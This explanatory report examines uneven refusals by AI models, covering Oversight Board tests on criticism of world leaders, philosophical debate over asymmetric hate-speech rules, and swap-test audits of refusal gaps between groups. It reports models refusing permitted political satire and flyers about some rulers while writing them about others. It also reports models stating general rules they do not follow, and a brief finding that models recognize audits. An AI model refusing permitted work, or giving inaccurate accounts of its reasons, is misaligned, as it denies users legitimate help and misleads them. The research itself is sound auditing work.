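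The Board's statistical analysis gives an odds ratio of 8.6, where the odds are refusals divided by fulfilled requests. The raw percentages give only about 3.2. The larger figure adjusts for differences between models, countries and targets, so it describes how much the odds of refusal rise for a given model and kind of target. The raw figure pools those cases with models that never refuse anything, which dilutes the effect.

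Models also refused flyers more often than limericks. A few of the refusals explicitly mentioned that people could use a flyer for collective action.

### Rules that applied only to some leaders

The clearest unequal treatment is in the flyers about named leaders. This table gives the number of refusals in five attempts for the three models that the Board describes in most detail.

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
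|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping (China) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn (Thailand) | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman (Saudi Arabia) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| King Sihamoni (Cambodia) | not given | 5 | 5 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan (Turkey) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te (Taiwan) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba (Japan) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric (Chile) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump (US) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III (UK) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

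The office a leader holds doesn't explain this pattern, since Charles and Vajiralongkorn are both kings. The models' own explanations don't either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer against Erdoğan with the words "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country", yet it wrote all five flyers against Trump. Gemini 3 Pro refused a flyer against Xi on the ground that it doesn't produce content attacking world leaders, but it produced such content about six of them. When it refused to criticize the Thai and Cambodian monarchs, it nearly always mentioned lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch.

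The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation for a refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause. The user is confidently told a general rule that the developer may never have written. Someone who asks only about Xi has no reason to doubt that rule, and would have to repeat the request with another leader's name to discover that the model doesn't apply it consistently.

Platforms usually allow harsher criticism of people with power and a large audience, as Meta does, but several of these models were most protective of rulers who already use criminal law against their critics.

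### Opinions and violence

When the researchers asked for opinions, the gap in refusals disappeared, and the models refused 41% of the time for both groups of jurisdictions. Refusal rates for these requests varied much more by developer than by country. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash refused most often, while Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and the two DeepSeek models almost never refused.

Anthropic trains Claude to treat competing viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". Fortune (2025) reported this when the company published results suggesting that Claude Sonnet 4.5 equaled or beat its competitors on neutrality. The same model refused 16% of requests for critical material about permissive jurisdictions and 59% of those about restrictive ones, so balance between political viewpoints evidently doesn't guarantee even treatment of foreign governments.

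When the models did answer, they were more likely to tell users to support permissive governments than restrictive ones, mostly because of Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 Fast. Llama described supporting permissive governments as a civic duty and cited human rights when it advised against supporting restrictive ones. The models were also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive governments than against permissive ones, mainly because of Llama and the two DeepSeek models. Their answers about whether a leader had done a good job didn't differ significantly between the two groups of governments.

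The protest result is probably less sinister than it looks. The researchers coded "no" as favorable to the government, but a model can answer "no" because protesters go to prison. Of the 232 answers that advised against protest in restrictive jurisdictions, 133 (57%) mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 18 of 145 (12%) in permissive ones.

DeepSeek's answers about China are harder to excuse this way. Across the three opinion questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 favored China's leaders and institutions in all 60 responses in which it gave an answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 84% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 favored Turkey's only 2% of the time, although Turkey also punishes critics.

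The models refused nearly all requests involving violence, 94% for permissive jurisdictions and 92% for restrictive ones. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, which never refused to write critical material, were again the most compliant. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a justification of violence 46% of the time, sometimes invoking a right to revolution. Only Grok had a meaningful gap between the two groups. It refused 61% of violent requests about permissive governments and 89% of those about restrictive ones, although it had treated the groups evenly on flyers.

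### What this comparison can and cannot establish

The comparison is between only ten countries, so the number of responses makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Asking a model five times for a flyer about Thailand gives a better estimate of how it handles Thailand, but adds no countries. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.75 to 27.1, so a real difference is likely but its size is very uncertain. The researchers also picked restrictive countries that are prominent in debates about content moderation. Models have presumably been trained on a lot of text about those countries' speech laws, and the gap might be smaller for a repressive government that is rarely in the news.

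Two of the ten jurisdictions don't fit the explanation that models are reproducing national laws. Taiwan protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other permissive jurisdictions, while Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% and 47.5%, respectively. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting the president, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Erdoğan. Models may be reacting to how sensitive a topic seems, which often but not always matches how strict the speech laws are. The highest refusal rate that Calvert (2026) singles out in *Chilling Political Dissent* is China's, at 45%, and Taiwan's status is among the topics most sensitive to Beijing.

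The wording of the flyer request also doesn't match the Board's example of demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest, lawfully, against China or Saudi Arabia. The template began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned, as in "There is a protest in Thailand", and nothing in it placed the user in Australia. A refusal could therefore reflect misplaced caution about a user who might be arrested. The limerick request mentioned no protest, so it is a better test of whether models simply shield these rulers. A flyer request that mentioned Brisbane would test the Board's example directly.

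The study may also understate how much models soften criticism, because it counted a limerick with a single negative remark about its target as compliance. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of how models discuss political figures, counts silent omissions as well as refusals. A similar measure would detect a flyer about Xi that leaves out the worst accusations.

Finally, the researchers tested the underlying models rather than the consumer apps, with the cloud providers' optional safety filters off and a standing instruction to follow the user's request exactly, so people who use the apps may see more refusals. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 in October 2025, both through the API and through the public website. One AI judge found that 18% of each model's website answers were moderated,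 compared with 9% of Gemini's API answers and 13% of GPT-5's. The AI judges in this experiment often disagreed with the human reviewers, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than the exact percentages. The experiment doesn't show whether the apps would widen the gap between countries or just refuse more of everything.

### When the user's location and language change

The Board held the user's location and language fixed and varied the leader. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) also varied the user's location and language in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a paper presented at the security conference NDSS. They collected over 700,000 responses from 15 models, most of them from early 2025 or before, to 1,118 sensitive statements in 13 languages. For models that run online, they used VPNs to send the statements from 12 countries.

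The models moderated 33.8% of responses to Zulu prompts, 27.6% to German ones and 22.4% to Portuguese ones. The researchers speculate that the models were trained on too little Zulu to judge it and so moderate cautiously. Among locations, Russia had the highest rate, 33.0% against an average of 29.8%. This may reflect which companies serve Russia, because only three of the eight online models worked there (DeepSeek, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 2), and Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest overall moderation rate of any model. Comparing locations within one model avoids this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated statements about German politics over 50% of the time from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil, although the researchers sent each statement only once.

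These percentages aren't comparable with the Board's. Lipphardt and colleagues include "soft" moderation, such as lengthy disclaimers or a change of subject, and they also count responses in which a model disagrees with a hateful remark about gay people. The Board counted only failures to do a specific task.

Both studies found that DeepSeek handled China differently from other models. In the NDSS paper, DeepSeek's online version moderated 47% of statements about China, compared with 20% for the other online models.

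Neither study shows how a model treats a flyer against the Thai king when someone in Bangkok asks for it in Thai, and one can't simply combine their results to find out. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), an audit of Microsoft's Copilot on election questions, found that Copilot blocked questions about US and EU elections at rates only 2% apart overall. In Dutch, however, it blocked 45% of the US questions and 25% of the EU ones. An English-only test can miss such a difference, or find one that doesn't occur in other languages.

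### Possible causes, and what the Board wants companies to do

Several explanations remain possible, and different ones may apply to different models.

Training data is one possible explanation. Text about a repressive government may contain many warnings about what happens to critics, and governments also shape what people publish. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, Associated Press, 2026) describes a May 2026 study in *Nature* that found that state-influenced text in other languages affects U.S.-built models. ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots. The effect they describe works mostly through language, so it can't by itself explain a gap among English prompts.

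The Board suspects that weak associations in the training data explain some of the differences, and that the more consistent behavior comes from later safety training, which teaches models to follow their developers' rules. Companies may also be weighing legal risk, since all six whose models the Board tested tell users not to break local laws. Deliberate restriction is most plausible for DeepSeek on China, but the Board's results don't prove it. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the research, writes that inadequate checking by the companies could explain many of the effects.

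The Oversight Board asks AI companies to do five things:

- disclose how they respond to government requests that affect a model, from training through to release
- publish a policy for demands that conflict with international human rights law
- tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has shaped an answer, and name the country
- look for speech restrictions that a model has learned unintentionally, and correct them
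- describe these measures in the documentation they give to businesses that build on the model

In 2024 Meta carried out a Board recommendation similar to the third of these on its own platforms, and it published evidence that users now learn when a government request led to a removal. The Board can oblige Meta to respond to its recommendations but has no power over other AI companies, so its requests are not binding on them, as The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* (2026) notes. Meta pays for the Board through a trust it doesn't control, and the Board reports that Meta had no part in the research. Meta's own model, Llama, got an unflattering result, which is some reassurance that the company stayed out of it.

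The Associated Press emailed several AI companies for comment on the study and got no immediate reply. Even a cooperative company might struggle to give the notices the Board wants. It can easily report a letter from a ministry, but if a model has learned to avoid mocking the Thai king without any such request, the company has nothing to report until someone runs the comparison.

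## When is unequal protection justified?

Few people would defend a model that writes a flyer against Donald Trump but refuses to write one against the Thai king. Other unequal rules have serious defenders, some of whom want rules much more unequal than Meta's.

Most of the arguments about unequal protection come from lawyers and philosophers asking what speech governments may punish. A company that deletes a post or declines a request does far less to a speaker than a criminal court does, so an argument too weak to justify a law might still justify a content rule. Deciding which groups to protect is much the same problem in both settings.

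### Equal words, unequal damage

In 1989 the American law professor Mari Matsuda proposed that the law punish only racist messages that claim a race is inferior, target a historically oppressed group, and are persecutorial, hateful and degrading. Because the target must be such a group, a leaflet calling Black Americans subhuman could be a crime, but the same leaflet about white Americans could not.

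The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Racist speech does more than upset people. It helps to keep its targets in an inferior position.
2. It does this by working together with other things that hold a group down, such as discrimination and violence.
3. Some groups face those things and others don't.
4. The same words therefore do more damage to some groups, and a rule meant to prevent that damage should cover the groups that suffer it.

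Matsuda cites a 1985 experiment by Greenberg and Pyszczynski as evidence that racist speech harms a group's position. In it, people who overheard a racist slur then judged members of the slurred group more harshly. Showing that the harm is unequal would also require testing insults aimed at a dominant group. Matsuda instead reasons from a single example, Malcolm X, who called white people devils and later took it back. Matsuda grants that such remarks hurt, but thinks they hurt less because white people can more easily retreat to their own group.

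Matsuda also cites the UN convention against racial discrimination as a sign that the world is coming to accept such bans. But the convention supports the ban better than it supports protecting some groups more than others, because it requires states to punish incitement to violence "against any race or group of persons of another colour", which includes white people.

An unequal rule can be the most accurate one available if insults about one group are much more likely to do serious harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that users post 1,000 insults about group A and 1,000 similar ones about group B, and that 800 of the insults about A and 200 of those about B do serious harm. A platform that bans all of them removes 1,000 harmless posts. If it bans only insults about A, it makes 400 mistakes, because it removes 200 harmless posts and leaves up 200 harmful ones. Judging every post individually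 would be more accurate only if moderators got fewer than one in five wrong. But the result depends on how often each kind of insult does serious harm, and real figures for that are hard to find. It also assumes that leaving up a harmful post is no worse than deleting a harmless one, which the people in B, who get no protection, may not accept.

### Does equal dignity call for unequal rules?

In *Dignity and Defamation* (2010), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends hate speech laws as a way to protect dignity, by which he means a person's standing as an equal member of society. In a decent society, people can leave home in the morning counting on fair treatment without having to think about it. Waldron calls this "assurance", an idea adapted from John Rawls. He compares it to street lighting, but it depends on millions of people not undermining it rather than on a utility company.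 People who put up racist posters attack that assurance and signal to other racists that they have company.

In the late 1970s, a racist agitator covered the streets of Leamington Spa, England, with posters showing Black Britons as apes. The judge sent the agitator to prison, saying in effect that a multiracial society can't function if people are free to describe their fellow citizens as beasts.

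I don't think Waldron's frequent discussion of vulnerable minorities amounts to an argument for Matsuda's kind of rule, though it can look like one.

Waldron holds that society owes the assurance to all its members and that one could make the case for it in any society, though a history of lynching or genocide makes the need more pressing. The Danish law he quotes protects people from attacks over their race, color, and national or ethnic origin, but does not specify particular races.

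Waldron's argument implies a symmetric rule, plus a reason to enforce it hardest where people have the least assurance of their equal standing. That is closer to Facebook's 2020 decision to give priority to the worst attacks than to Matsuda's proposal. The argument could even count against unequal rules, because a law that protected only some citizens from being called vermin would be an official statement about whose standing matters.

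Robert Simpson's *Dignity, Harm, and Hate Speech* (2013) similarly quotes the legal scholar R. George Wright, who says that respect for dignity favors "formally uniform hate speech rules". Simpson's own objection is that to "infringe" someone's dignity can mean either treating them as an inferior or actually lowering their status. He imagines a bigot who abuses a mixed-ethnicity couple at work. The bigot behaves appallingly but is mistaken about the couple's status, which both the law and most people's attitudes secure. To justify a general ban, its defenders would have to show that hate speech helps cause a social hierarchy and is not just a symptom of it. Simpson thinks Waldron fails to show this, and Matsuda's claim that racist speech helps to keep groups down needs the same proof.

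Waldron's partial answer is that the loss of assurance is a harm in itself. The couple might start avoiding the staff kitchen even though their legal rights haven't changed, and researchers could measure that by asking people which places they now avoid. But Waldron only hopes that hate speech laws reduce discrimination or violence, and doesn't try to show that they do.

### Who ranks the groups?

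Under a rule like Matsuda's, someone has to decide which groups count as oppressed. Matsuda argues that courts can do this because they establish difficult facts all the time, and that wealth, mobility, comfort, health and survival show which groups are at the bottom.

These indicators sometimes conflict. Matsuda mentions Asian Americans who prosper but hold jobs below their abilities, and Jews who have reached equality at work but still face threats and harassment. A committee that looked at income would rank both groups very differently from one that looked at hate crimes. On a platform, the committee would be company employees, who have interests of their own, as the fate of the Facebook researchers' five-group list suggests.

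The ranking also changes with location. Matsuda notes that Catholics meet little discrimination in some American communities and vile bigotry in others. The differences between countries are larger. Hindus are the majority in India and a small minority in Pakistan, and the same post about them can reach readers in both. A platform could keep a separate list of protected groups for each country, but governments would then have a strong interest in which groups were on their list.

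Unequal protection is also harder to justify when people are advantaged in some ways and disadvantaged in others. Matsuda argues that a successful member of an oppressed group still feels the "downward tug" of the group's status, and reports that minority law professors trade stories of police harassment. This argument supports protecting a wealthy Black lawyer, but it doesn't justify leaving a homeless white man unprotected because other white people are doing well.

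Some cases also depend on the speaker's identity. Matsuda would tolerate angry Zionist speech that grows out of the Jewish experience of persecution, but not if the speaker appeals to white supremacy. A court might be able to draw that line after days of testimony, but a moderator with a few seconds would need a cruder rule. Facebook's old rule about subsets shows how badly a crude rule for combined identities can work.

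Matsuda's best reply is that some cases are clear even though others are hard. It is obvious which race American law enslaved, and refusing to use the concept of subordination because its boundaries are unclear amounts to denying that subordination exists. This is a good defense of a short list of protected groups for one country, but a weaker defense of a list that a company would apply worldwide.

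### Taking sides

The main alternative is for rules to name characteristics, such as race or religion, rather than specific groups. People who list the groups that deserve protection have to judge current social conflicts, and they usually belong to one side. A rule about characteristics protects whichever group is under attack, in any country, and still works if the groups' fortunes change.

The best-known statement of the worry that unequal protection amounts to taking sides is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992). In 1990, several teenagers allegedly burned a cross in a Black family's yard. The city charged one of them under an ordinance against symbols that arouse "anger, alarm or resentment" on grounds of race, color, creed, religion or gender. Minnesota's courts had read the ordinance as covering only "fighting words", insults that are likely to provoke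 violence and that governments may ban.

The justices struck the ordinance down unanimously but disagreed about why. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for a majority of five. According to the opinions on FindLaw, a legal information site, he held that even when a government may ban a whole category of speech, it may not ban only the parts that express ideas it dislikes. Under the ordinance, a protester could insult "anti-Catholic bigots" on a sign but couldn't direct the same insult at "papists". Scalia wrote that the city had no authority to "license one side of a debate to fight freestyle" and make the other follow the rules of boxing.

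This supports naming characteristics less than it seems to, because the St. Paul ordinance already did so. Scalia found the ordinance one-sided even though it protected white and Black people alike, partly because it left out hostility based on political affiliation, union membership or homosexuality. By that reasoning, choosing which characteristics to list also takes sides, and Meta's list has the same fault. Scalia even said that a ban on fighting words directed at particular groups could be valid if it satisfied the Equal Protection Clause.

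The decision doesn't bind Meta or OpenAI, since the First Amendment restricts only governments. But Scalia's boxing comparison is still a useful way to check whether a content rule lets one side of an argument use attacks that it forbids to the other.

Justice John Paul Stevens agreed that the ordinance was too broad but rejected Scalia's reasoning. Stevens argued that special harms justify special rules. He said the law may punish lighting a fire near an ammunition dump more severely than burning trash in a vacant lot, and it could ban threats against the elderly in particular if threats injure them more. Stevens also denied that the ordinance favored either side, because neither could attack the other's race or religion. Scalia called the special-harm argument "wordplay" because, he said, only the idea that causes the injury sets it apart.

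Scalia accepted a special law against threatening the President, reasoning that the grounds for banning threats apply with special force to a President. Justice Byron White pointed out that the grounds for banning fighting words also apply with special force to groups that have suffered discrimination, and his argument seems the better one. The Court soon limited the decision. An encyclopedia entry, *R. A. V. v. City of St. Paul 505 U.S. 377 (1992)*, cites *Wisconsin v. Mitchell*, a ruling a year later that upheld heavier penalties for bias crimes.

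Scalia said the city could instead have passed an ordinance that didn't single out specific content, according to MTSU, a university in Tennessee. A platform could do the equivalent by removing every vicious insult, whoever it was about. That would protect every group equally, but it would delete a lot of ordinary political abuse that Meta currently allows.

### Attacks on people and attacks on beliefs

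Meta lets users attack Islam but not Muslims. Waldron defends this distinction by comparing it to libel law, which protects people's reputations but not their convictions. Publishing the claim that all Muslims are terrorists attacks their standing as citizens, but ridiculing the Koran does not, however much distress it causes. The publisher's summary of Waldron's *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012) gives the example of a newspaper cartoon that shows a religious leader as a terrorist, which may be offensive but lies outside the law's reach.

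Laws that protect beliefs can also harm other minorities. In 1977 a private prosecutor in England won a conviction against the publishers of *Gay News* for the old crime of blasphemous libel, over a poem about the body of Jesus.

Many believers would reply that their religion is part of who they are, and that an insult to the Prophet hurts more than an insult to themselves. Waldron admits that the distinction is delicate and that fear, offense and humiliation usually come mixed together. A rough way to catch writers who name a religion but mean its followers is to add the words "and its followers deserve the same treatment as everyone else". "Islam is false" still makes sense with that addition, but "Islam turns its followers into animals" doesn't.

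The distinction between attacking a belief and attacking people works less well for other characteristics. Race has no doctrine, so an attack on a race can only be an attack on people. With gender identity, people disagree about whether there is a belief to attack. Critics say they are rejecting a theory about sex, while many transgender people hear a denial of who they are. The Oversight Board's objection to the word "transgenderism" also depends on whether there is such a belief.

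### Mocking the powerful and mocking the weak

Comedians distinguish "punching up", or mocking people with more power, from "punching down". The usual argument for allowing more punching up is that ridicule is one of the few ways ordinary people can challenge the powerful, who can easily withstand it.

Waldron uses the history of seditious libel, the old crime of bringing a government into contempt, to argue that minorities now need protection more than governments do. When Congress passed the Sedition Act in 1798, the federal government looked fragile. Critics denounced George Washington as a thief and a traitor, and a crowd stoned Alexander Hamilton in New York. In Waldron's view, governments have since become strong enough to shrug off such attacks, while the equal standing of minorities is still a recent and fragile achievement. Officials, unlike members of a minority, have also chosen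 their position. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court made it hard for officials to win libel suits, on the idea that people who take public office must develop a thick skin.

The argument for allowing jokes about the powerful is much weaker for groups than for individuals. A president has power, but most men and most white people have very little, and a joke about either group also targets its homeless members. Antisemites have long claimed that Jews control the banks and the newspapers, so in their own view they are mocking the powerful. A platform that let people who tell jokes decide who is powerful would have to allow antisemitic ones.

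Defenders can avoid this by allowing ridicule only of the power that particular people hold and how they use it. This version of the argument permits jokes about a king or a bank's directors, but not jokes about someone's ancestry on the theory that their relatives run the bank. It's much easier to defend, but it no longer justifies a general rule that users may mock men and not women.

Powerful people sometimes need more protection than others. Stevens thought the law could punish threats against high officials more severely because they can cause substantial social disruption. A prime minister may therefore need more protection than a shopkeeper from threats, though less from mockery.

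Enforcers can also misjudge satire, whoever it is about. Matsuda mentions a case in Windsor, Ontario, where the authorities prosecuted members of the French-speaking minority for a mock anti-French pamphlet they had published to show how absurd the bigotry was.

### A test for a principled asymmetry

The objections above suggest four requirements for an unequal rule:

1. The rule maker states a reason for the difference, and the reason isn't just the name of the favored group. Otherwise nobody can tell a principle from sympathy for one side, which was Scalia's worry.
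2. Evidence supports the reason. Simpson's point is that a plausible story about harm doesn't show that the harm occurs.
3. The rule maker applies the reason to every comparable case, as White demanded of Scalia. This includes other countries and groups that nobody had in mind.
4. The rule maker accepts the results when they are unwelcome.

Matsuda is clearer than most about when special treatment should end. Under her proposal, a group loses the special tolerance for its angry speech once it reaches an equal or dominant position. Protecting groups because of past persecution is more awkward, because the same reason would cover landlords in China, many of whom the Communists killed during land reform. Rule makers who find that absurd must have a narrower reason for protecting the groups they chose, and they should state it.

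This test shows only whether a rule follows from a reason, so a rule can pass it and still be bad. For example, a company that protected only the groups its advertisers cared about could state that reason, prove it and apply it everywhere. The test also doesn't predict what the public prefers.

### Age

Meta doesn't protect age by itself, so users may compare old people in general to insects. Most people pass through both youth and old age, so age doesn't divide them into permanent castes. That is a good reason for leaving age out, and a decent reason to allow jokes about teenagers and pensioners.

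But the reason also applies to serious disease, which anyone can get and which Meta protects in full. If Meta protects sick people because they are vulnerable, small children and the very old are vulnerable too. The test therefore supports allowing "old people can't drive" but not "old people are parasites and should die". Meta could do this by giving age the partial protection it gives migrants.

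### Occupation

People mostly choose their jobs and are responsible for how they do them. Waldron uses a distinction from the philosopher Stephen Darwall to explain why the contempt many people felt for bankers after the 2008 financial crisis was acceptable. People may withhold "appraisal respect", which depends on what someone has done, but they owe everyone a basic "recognition respect", even someone guilty of terrible crimes. A user who calls bankers greedy withholds only appraisal respect, while one who says they aren't human withholds recognition respect.

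Choice can't be the whole reason for leaving occupation out, because people can also leave a religion, and Meta protects religion fully. Accountability is a better reason, since police officers and bankers make decisions that affect other people. Applied consistently, that reason would justify harsh generalizations about them but not about cleaners, who have little power over anyone. It would also expose journalists and content moderators to the same abuse as bankers, which the people who write the rules may not want.

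Meta gives no reason for partially protecting occupation. The policy therefore fails the requirement of a stated reason, and nobody outside the company can check whether it meets the other requirements.

### Religion and atheism

Meta's list includes "religious affiliation", which leaves it unclear whether people without a religion are protected. The usual reasons for protecting believers also apply to atheists, who can be hated for what they think about God and have a history of persecution. Waldron quotes the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that English common law punished denying God's existence with fines and imprisonment.

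One possible reason to protect believers but not atheists is that dress or a place of worship makes some believers easy to find and attack. But Meta also protects Catholics, most of whom look like everyone else. Evidence that atheists face less hostility in a particular country could justify giving posts attacking them lower priority there, but not leaving them out of the rule.

Consistent rules would have unwelcome results for both sides. Some religious users would have posts removed for saying that atheists have no morals, even if the users sincerely believe this. Atheists would have to tolerate posts calling atheism evil, just as Muslims have to tolerate posts calling Islam evil.

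### Meta's mental-illness allowance

Meta says it lets users call gay and transgender people mentally ill because of political and religious debate and because people use words like "weird" casually.

A better defense could draw on Waldron, who would ban hate speech only on issues that are "settled", such as race, to avoid cutting off democratic debate. Many countries are still arguing about gay and transgender rights, which could justify protecting these groups less. But those arguments are mostly about marriage, sports, schools and medical treatment. Whether being gay is an illness is a medical question, and the American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its list of disorders in 1973. The defense is somewhat stronger for gender identity, because doctors still diagnose gender dysphoria, the distress that a mismatch between body and identity can cause. But that is a diagnosis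 of distress, and it doesn't make everyone who is transgender mentally ill.

Meta hasn't shown that people need to accuse anyone of illness to have these debates. Someone can argue that homosexuality is a sin, or that transgender women shouldn't compete in women's races, without calling anyone ill. The accusation is also an attack on people, so the freedom to attack beliefs doesn't cover it.

Meta doesn't apply these reasons consistently to other groups either. Religion is fiercely debated in politics, and people casually call believers crazy, yet believers keep full protection. In an argument between a gay user and a Catholic one, only the Catholic may call the other's group mentally ill. This resembles the one-sided fight Scalia described. Meta could remove the inequality by allowing the accusation against every group or banning it entirely.

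## Do AI models refuse requests about some groups more than others?

Meta publishes its rule on which groups users may call mentally ill, but a model's refusals may follow no published rule, so researchers have to send it requests and count how often it refuses. Studies since 2025 have found some very large gaps between groups. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, refused to write jokes in which a wealthy person mocks a poor one 67.5 percentage points more often than the reverse. But the largest gaps come from models that developers have since replaced, and there is less evidence on newer models, with more mixed results.

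### How a swap test works

A swap test has four steps:

1. Write request templates with a blank where the name of the group goes.
2. Fill the blank with each group in turn and change nothing else.
3. Send every version to the model and code each answer as a refusal or not.
4. Compare the refusal rates.

Kim and colleagues (April 2026) wrote 80 templates that ask for jokes. Half ask for harmless jokes, such as a lighthearted one about someone's hairstyle, and half for hostile ones, such as a joke that attacks someone for being lazy. They filled in the speaker and target from 33 identities in ten categories, pairing identities only within a category, so a White speaker could joke about Asian people but not about janitors. This gave 121 combinations of speaker and target, including 33 in which the two are the same. Adding versions that named no speaker brought the total to 12,320 requests, which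 they sent once to each of five models.

GPT-4o coded the answers, counting each one as a refusal unless it contained a joke that fit the request. A pleasant joke in place of a nasty one therefore counted as a refusal. A human annotator agreed with its coding on 97% of 1,540 answers. GPT-4o was also one of the models under test, which could have biased its coding, but the researchers repeated the coding with Llama 3 70B and got gaps in the same direction for 42 of the 44 pairs of different groups. The two exceptions had gaps of less than 5 points.

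As before, the asymmetric refusal rate is the difference in refusal rates between requests for A joking about B and requests for B joking about A. The speaker effect is the change in refusals when a request names a speaker.

### The arithmetic behind one gap

For Black and White people, GPT-4o's asymmetric refusal rate was 43.8 points. Each of the 80 templates is worth 1.25 points, so the gap amounts to 35 templates. The rates on each side follow from what Kim and colleagues report about types of refusal. When a White speaker joked about Black people, 62.7% of GPT-4o's refusals were direct, with no alternative on offer. In the other direction, 25% were direct and 47.5% came with a substitute joke. Given a gap of 35 templates, only one pair of counts produces those percentages:

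- White speaker, Black target: 75 of 80 refused (93.75%)
- Black speaker, White target: 40 of 80 refused (50%)

If the two sets of answers are independent samples, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.9375 × 0.0625 / 80 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 80) ≈ 0.062,

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32 to 56 points. The samples aren't really independent, because both use the same templates, but this makes little difference here. GPT-4o complied with only five of the requests with a White speaker, so at most five templates can have gone against the trend. Depending on how many did, the paired interval is somewhere between 33–55 and 30–57 points. Luck is therefore a very unlikely explanation, though the true gap could be a third smaller than the published one.

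Only 40 of the templates are hostile, so these counts mean GPT-4o refused at least 35 of the 40 harmless ones when a White speaker joked about Black people.

The speaker's race mattered too. GPT-4o refused 84% of requests for jokes about Black people when no speaker was named, 94% when the speaker was White, and 49% when the speaker was Black. Naming a Black speaker did not significantly change how often it refused jokes about White people, so most of the 43.8-point gap probably comes from who the joke was about.

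### Where swap tests go wrong

**Swapping group names can change a text's meaning in unintended ways.** *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a program that swaps "black" and "white" in a model's answers, and it needs exceptions for phrases such as "White House" and "Black Friday". Other problems are harder to catch. One of Kim's templates asks for a harmless observation about the target's spending habits, which is an odd request when the target is an atheist but invites an old antisemitic stereotype when the target is Jewish. A joke about a poor person's spending habits is also a joke about being poor, which may explain part of the gap on wealth.

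**Models can give different answers to the same request.** Kim's team sent each request only once, at a setting that makes answers vary. An auditor can measure this variation by sending identical requests repeatedly. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recommends reporting it as a "noise floor", along with the smallest difference the audit could reliably detect. With 80 templates and refusal rates near 50%, a simple comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 22 percentage points. With 800 templates, it has the same chance of detecting a gap of about 7 points.

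**Many comparisons produce some false alarms.** Testing 44 pairs of groups on five models takes 220 comparisons, and about 11 of them would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance, even if every model treated every group identically. Statistical corrections for this can change the conclusion. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) swapped applicants' names in 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. The paper also found that models nearly always recognized an obvious audit as an audit, which is a concern for any test that names the groups outright.

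An asymmetric refusal rate is an absolute value, so a rate of 20 points could favor either group. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) found, in one of its tests of moral judgment, that two models leaned one way on gender and three leaned the other way. Averaging the absolute values would hide that difference. Random variation also raises the average, because an absolute value can't be negative. A model that ignored the groups and refused at random half the time would still have an average asymmetric refusal rate of about 6 points over 80 templates.

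Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) use a better method in *PowerBench*. They count the requests whose outcome changes in each direction after a swap, b and c, and report (b − c)/(b + c), which runs from −1 to 1 and whose sign shows which direction was more common. For GPT-4o's Black and White jokes, this would be between 0.78 and 1, so nearly every template whose outcome changed did so in the same direction. When they use absolute values, they subtract what chance alone would produce. They also tested the method by swapping two neutral countries, where a sound method should find no difference, and it found none.

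**Auditors can miscount refusals.** Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small models what should be done for Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions who needed things like housing or care. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. The researchers' software originally looked for "I can't" with a straight apostrophe and missed 20 refusals that had a curly one, all of them about North Koreans. Leaving those out would have cut the ratio of North Korean to American refusals from 1.76 to 1.15.

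Many bias audits discard refusals and score only the remaining answers, so they can't show whether a model refuses requests about some groups more than others. Including the refusals didn't help much, because most of the scoring tools rated a polite refusal as unbiased. One word list flagged every refusal, but only because it contained "can", which the software had split off from "can't". Even when refusals are counted correctly, a higher rate for North Korea may not reflect bias, since the country is under heavy sanctions and legal concerns may lead a model to refuse.

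### Jokes about 33 identities

The table shows the pair of groups with the largest gap in refusal rates, in percentage points, for each of Kim's ten categories. In every pair, models refused more often when the target was the group named first.

| Pair | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, wealthy | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
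| Physically disabled, able-bodied | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| Black, White | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Gay, straight | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
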